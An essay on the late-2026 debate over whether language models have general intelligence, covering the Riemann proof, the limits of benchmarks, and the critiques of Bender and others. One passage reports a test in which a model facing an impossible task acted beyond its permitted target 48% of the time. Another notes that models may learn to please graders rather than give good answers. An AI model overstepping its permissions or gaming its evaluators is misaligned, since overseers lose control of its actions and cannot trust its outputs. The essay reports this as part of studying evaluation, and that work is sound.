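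In February 2026, months before the Riemann proof, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). The four researchers, from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, point out that we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They think we should judge machines the same way.

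Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence used by Chen and colleagues. The lowest requires basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level work in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues placed the best models in the first two tiers and argued that the third is irrelevant, since hardly any people reach it. The Riemann proof would be a strong candidate for the third tier, although a mathematician guided the early work.

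They then argue that intelligence doesn't have to be free of error, cover every skill or work as a brain does, though people often assume it must. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reply to the complaint that models have no goals of their own: the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, and an oracle that was always accurate would still count as intelligent. They answer the complaint that models need far more text than a child does by noting that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year.

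Philosophers objected in the comments on that page. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, then dismiss tasks that involve a body as an "anthropocentric bias", even though the definition itself refers to humans. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it would not apply to the narrower claim that the models have broad ability in tasks done through text.

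Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In principle, a huge table listing a good reply to every possible conversation could pass any written test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When we credit a person with intelligence, we also rely on knowing that a human brain produced the answers. The example shows that good output can't be a definition of intelligence, but it is less useful for judging an actual model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for all texts of 1,000 tokens would need about 10^4,699 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A model that fits on a server must compute most of its replies some other way, which may or may not deserve to be called intelligent. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent,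 which is the point in dispute.

Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* on April 9. We attribute intelligence to people, Vannacci argues, because we have no other explanation for their behaviour, whereas we can already explain the behaviour of language models by statistical prediction of tokens. On this view, to establish general intelligence, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for what the system does. Vannacci adds in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer statement in Italian, that such proof is possible in principle but that nobody has provided it.

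No program could meet this standard, because a program's mechanism always fully accounts for its output. By the same standard, humans would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists worked out how the brain produces thought. The mechanism Vannacci names also describes how developers trained the model, which explains no more about a particular proof than natural selection explains about how an eye focuses.

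*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published in *Nature* and in a fuller version online, is the longest reply and is about breadth. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on individual tests don't establish it. They cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers. Similar output can therefore come from different methods, and the difference appears when conditions change.

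Quattrociocchi and colleagues, writing before the proofs of autumn 2026, discounted the early successes on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those had stayed open through neglect rather than difficulty. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which some of the best mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 160 years. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument about breadth holds up better. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap is small, but it shows that exceptional ability in one field is a poor guide to ability in others.

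### What a benchmark score measures

Bender criticised the use of benchmarks as evidence of general ability before ChatGPT existed. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Bender and three colleagues compared such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world. Any test is a finite collection of items that particular people chose for particular reasons. It may measure performance on a well-defined task, but the researchers argued that no collection, however large, can represent general ability.

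*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising scores can't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them. Tests designed for people may also reveal less about models. A short exam can tell us a lot about a person because someone who is good at one kind of reasoning is usually good at similar kinds. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that models don't follow this pattern and that their abilities are "jagged", meaning that they can fail at tasks very similar to ones they do well.

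The essay gives examples of several ways a score can mislead:

- GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems.
- Researchers at Apple added a useless detail to simple sums about picking kiwis, namely that five of the fruit were smaller than average. The models they tested did substantially worse on such versions.
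- A program for diagnosing skin cancer was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the suspicious ones.

The software around a model can also affect its score. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, grew out of Chollet's attempt to test something that developers can't give a model through training data. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, ARC Prize recorded both results, the higher one with a "Provider Adapter". Both scores are real, but they are for different systems built on the same model.

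### Why a checked proof is better evidence

A new proof avoids most of these problems. The model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Superficial cues aren't enough to produce one, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a false step. The proof is valid whether the model understood the problem or stumbled on the answer. People still have to check that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but it is short, and several outsiders have examined it.

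A proof is much weaker evidence of how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that companies announce successes and not failures. Tao adds that outsiders rarely learn how much computing a result took, how much human experts helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Reliance on the literature is a matter of degree. A model might copy a forgotten paper, or it might combine known techniques in a new way, as much human research does.

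Adamczewski and Bloom built a test that removes most of this uncertainty. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. Five models then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Including failed attempts, each solution cost at most about $10,000.

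Solving two problems that no human had solved is impressive, and most mathematicians would presumably solve none. But someone who had read only a list of announcements would expect far more. The low rate is consistent with the Riemann proof, because a mathematician guided that search and it had no $300 limit. Results like these will probably go out of date quickly, as the Tier 4 scores did.

### Whether the sceptical view can be tested

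Some defenders think that no result would persuade the critics. Gilestro uses the term "mimicry trap" for deciding in advance that something can't be intelligent and then explaining away its performance as imitation. This happened in the eighteenth century, when white readers refused to accept the poems of Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved, as evidence of her intellect. Gilestro, whose laboratory studies insects, also sees it in how people have responded to experiments on bees. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved, so they weren't simply copying.

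Gilestro proposes asking sceptics what evidence would change their minds, to separate reasonable doubt from the trap. Their answer should describe a test that someone could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and be fixed before the results arrive. Doubts about whether a model's words connect to the world, or whether a benchmark is valid, can meet these conditions, but a demand for "genuine understanding" does not if nobody can say how to detect it.

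"Stochastic parrot" is hard to judge by this standard, since people use it for several claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven of them.

| Claim | Could evidence refute it? |
|---|---|
| Models only store which tokens follow which | Yes, and studies of their internal states have |
| Their apparent reasoning collapses on unfamiliar material | Yes, and the evidence against it is growing |
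| They can't revise beliefs, because training has ended | Yes, since they can use new information in a prompt |
| They lack the internal process that reasoning requires | Only if someone specifies the process |
| They have no goals | Partly, depending on what counts as a goal |
| They can't take part in language, because nobody can hold them to account | No, because this concerns their social role |
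| They lack some essence that no behaviour could reveal | No |

The essay argues that critics can switch from a refuted claim to another without admitting it. This may be true of the public debate, but it isn't good evidence about any particular critic. A reader commented below the essay that its list omits the claim Bender and Koller made most carefully, which is that words must connect to something outside language.

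Bender says "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis. This is a reasonable reply to people who claim that a new benchmark result has refuted the phrase, since nobody can refute a metaphor by experiment. But a description can be inaccurate, and the sentence that contains the phrase makes two claims, that models combine word sequences "haphazardly" and that they do so without reference to meaning. Studies of how models work provide direct evidence about the first claim, but whether they provide evidence about the second depends on what meaning is.

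Several of her other statements do make predictions.

| Statement | What would count against it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model (2020) | Correct sums by a model trained only to predict text | GPT-3 had already produced them |
| Models do well on tests of understanding by using superficial cues (2021) | Scores that survive when researchers remove the cues | Right about BERT; much less so for newer models |
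| Models reproduce the prejudices in their text (2021) | Equal treatment of the groups concerned | Still true for dialect; developers have reversed the bias against Black names in hiring |
| When a chatbot is right, "this is just by chance" (2024) | Accuracy far above guessing | False if it is about accuracy |
| A search chatbot that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time (2024) | Users whom the better chatbot misleads less often | No measurements |

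The 2021 paper supported its statement about cues with an experiment by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao. BERT had chosen the right premise for an argument 77% of the time, nearly as often as untrained people, but it was relying on words such as "not" that happened to occur more often in right answers. When the researchers balanced those words across right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell to about chance. The experiment was good science and correct about the models of the time, but it was a mistake to treat a fault in those models as evidence about what larger ones could ever do.

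Bender and Koller met part of Gilestro's standard because they named tests that someone could run, such as doing sums and counting the jumping dogs in a photograph. But when models passed some of these tests, the critics mostly changed their account of what the tests measure. The defenders should make a similar commitment. Chen and colleagues explain why invented facts, missing goals, the lack of a body and slow learning don't count against general intelligence, and they should also say which failures would.

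### The five claims and the new evidence

The Riemann proof has no bearing on the claim that web text leaves people out. A theorem is the same in every language and dialect, so a model can prove it without having read any African American Language or Chichewa. More capable models may serve neglected groups better, as large multilingual models sometimes do, but only tests with those groups can show this, and mathematical benchmarks include no such tests.

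Poor documentation weakens the evidence of capability. If outsiders can't search the training text, they can't rule out that a model had already seen a test's questions. Companies that want people to believe their scores therefore have a reason to open their corpora, or at least to let independent researchers search them. Evaluators can manage without this access by testing models on unpublished questions and new theorems, and such tests have become more important partly because the corpora are secret.

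The new results bear most directly on the idea that a model's faults come from its text. On tasks whose answers can be checked, a model can do better than what it has read, contrary to what people sometimes mean by "garbage in, garbage out". The web contained many failed attempts at the Riemann hypothesis and no correct proof, and a model still helped to find one. Reinforcement learning can reward what works even when it is rare in the text, because a checker supplies information that the text lacks. There is no comparable checker for prejudice. Two raters may disagree about whether a description of a disabled person is insulting, and they have no program that can settle the question.

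Whether the growth in capability answers Bender and Koller's argument about meaning is harder to judge. A formal proof is a string of symbols that Lean accepts or rejects by form alone, so checking it requires no knowledge of what a prime number is. Someone who believes that models handle only form can therefore argue that they should excel at mathematics in particular. But finding a proof is much harder than checking one. It requires choosing useful steps from an astronomical number of legal ones, an ability that the description of models as "haphazardly stitching together" words would not lead us to expect. Lin suggests a middle position, that models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains but lack the kind that comes from a body and lasting experience. That fits the evidence well, although Bender would say that it changes the meaning of "understanding".

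Capability is also easy to confuse with reliability, because a checker can turn an unreliable model into a reliable system. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 459. Lean rejects the failures, so the mathematician sees only a correct proof. Someone who asks the same model for a single answer, and can't check it, gets a wrong one 99% of the time. The Riemann proof therefore shows what a model can do with a checker, but not how much to trust a chatbot's unchecked advice about a tenancy agreement.

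There is also separate evidence that conduct improves. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one kind of fault, in a test that OpenAI designed after a real incident. On OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for Sol. Progress there has been much less dramatic than in mathematics.

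### Tasks that nobody can mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

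The way developers train models makes such a gap likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can mark millions of attempts quickly and correctly. There is no comparable check for whether a history lesson is good, a job reference is fair or a plan for a hospital is sensible. Developers can use human raters or another model instead, but those judges are slower or less accurate, and a model may learn to produce answers that these judges rate highly rather than answers that are good. Much of the critics' evidence comes from tasks of this kind, while the defenders' best evidence comes from mathematics and programming, which helps explain why both sides are so confident.

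The range of checkable tasks can grow, since people keep finding ways to check vague ones. Mathematicians could not have checked a proof of 17 million lines without Lean and the years of work that went into its library. Some medical tasks may become checkable too, because a diagnosis can eventually turn out right or wrong. It is harder to imagine a way to check whether a news summary is fair to each side.

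Some critics don't want to argue about performance at all. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject both the people who use the parrot metaphor to deny that models work and those who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. For them, the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They ask what people lose when they hand over thinking to a machine, what schools teach under the name of "AI literacy", and whose jobs disappear, especially in work that women mostly do. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij have also argued that AI systems are "decoys" for psychologists, who may mistake good performance on a task for human-like thought.

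No benchmark can refute this position, but researchers can investigate parts of it, such as whether students who use chatbots learn less, and who loses work. The Yale Review essay mentions one harm that already exists: companies employ thousands of people, often in poor countries, to rate models' output, and some of them have to read horrific material so that the models will avoid it. Ray and Guest's question about thinking also applies to the Riemann proof. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, and nobody can read 17 million lines. The 76,000-line version is short enough for people to study, though it will take them far longer than the day Lean's community needed to certify the original.
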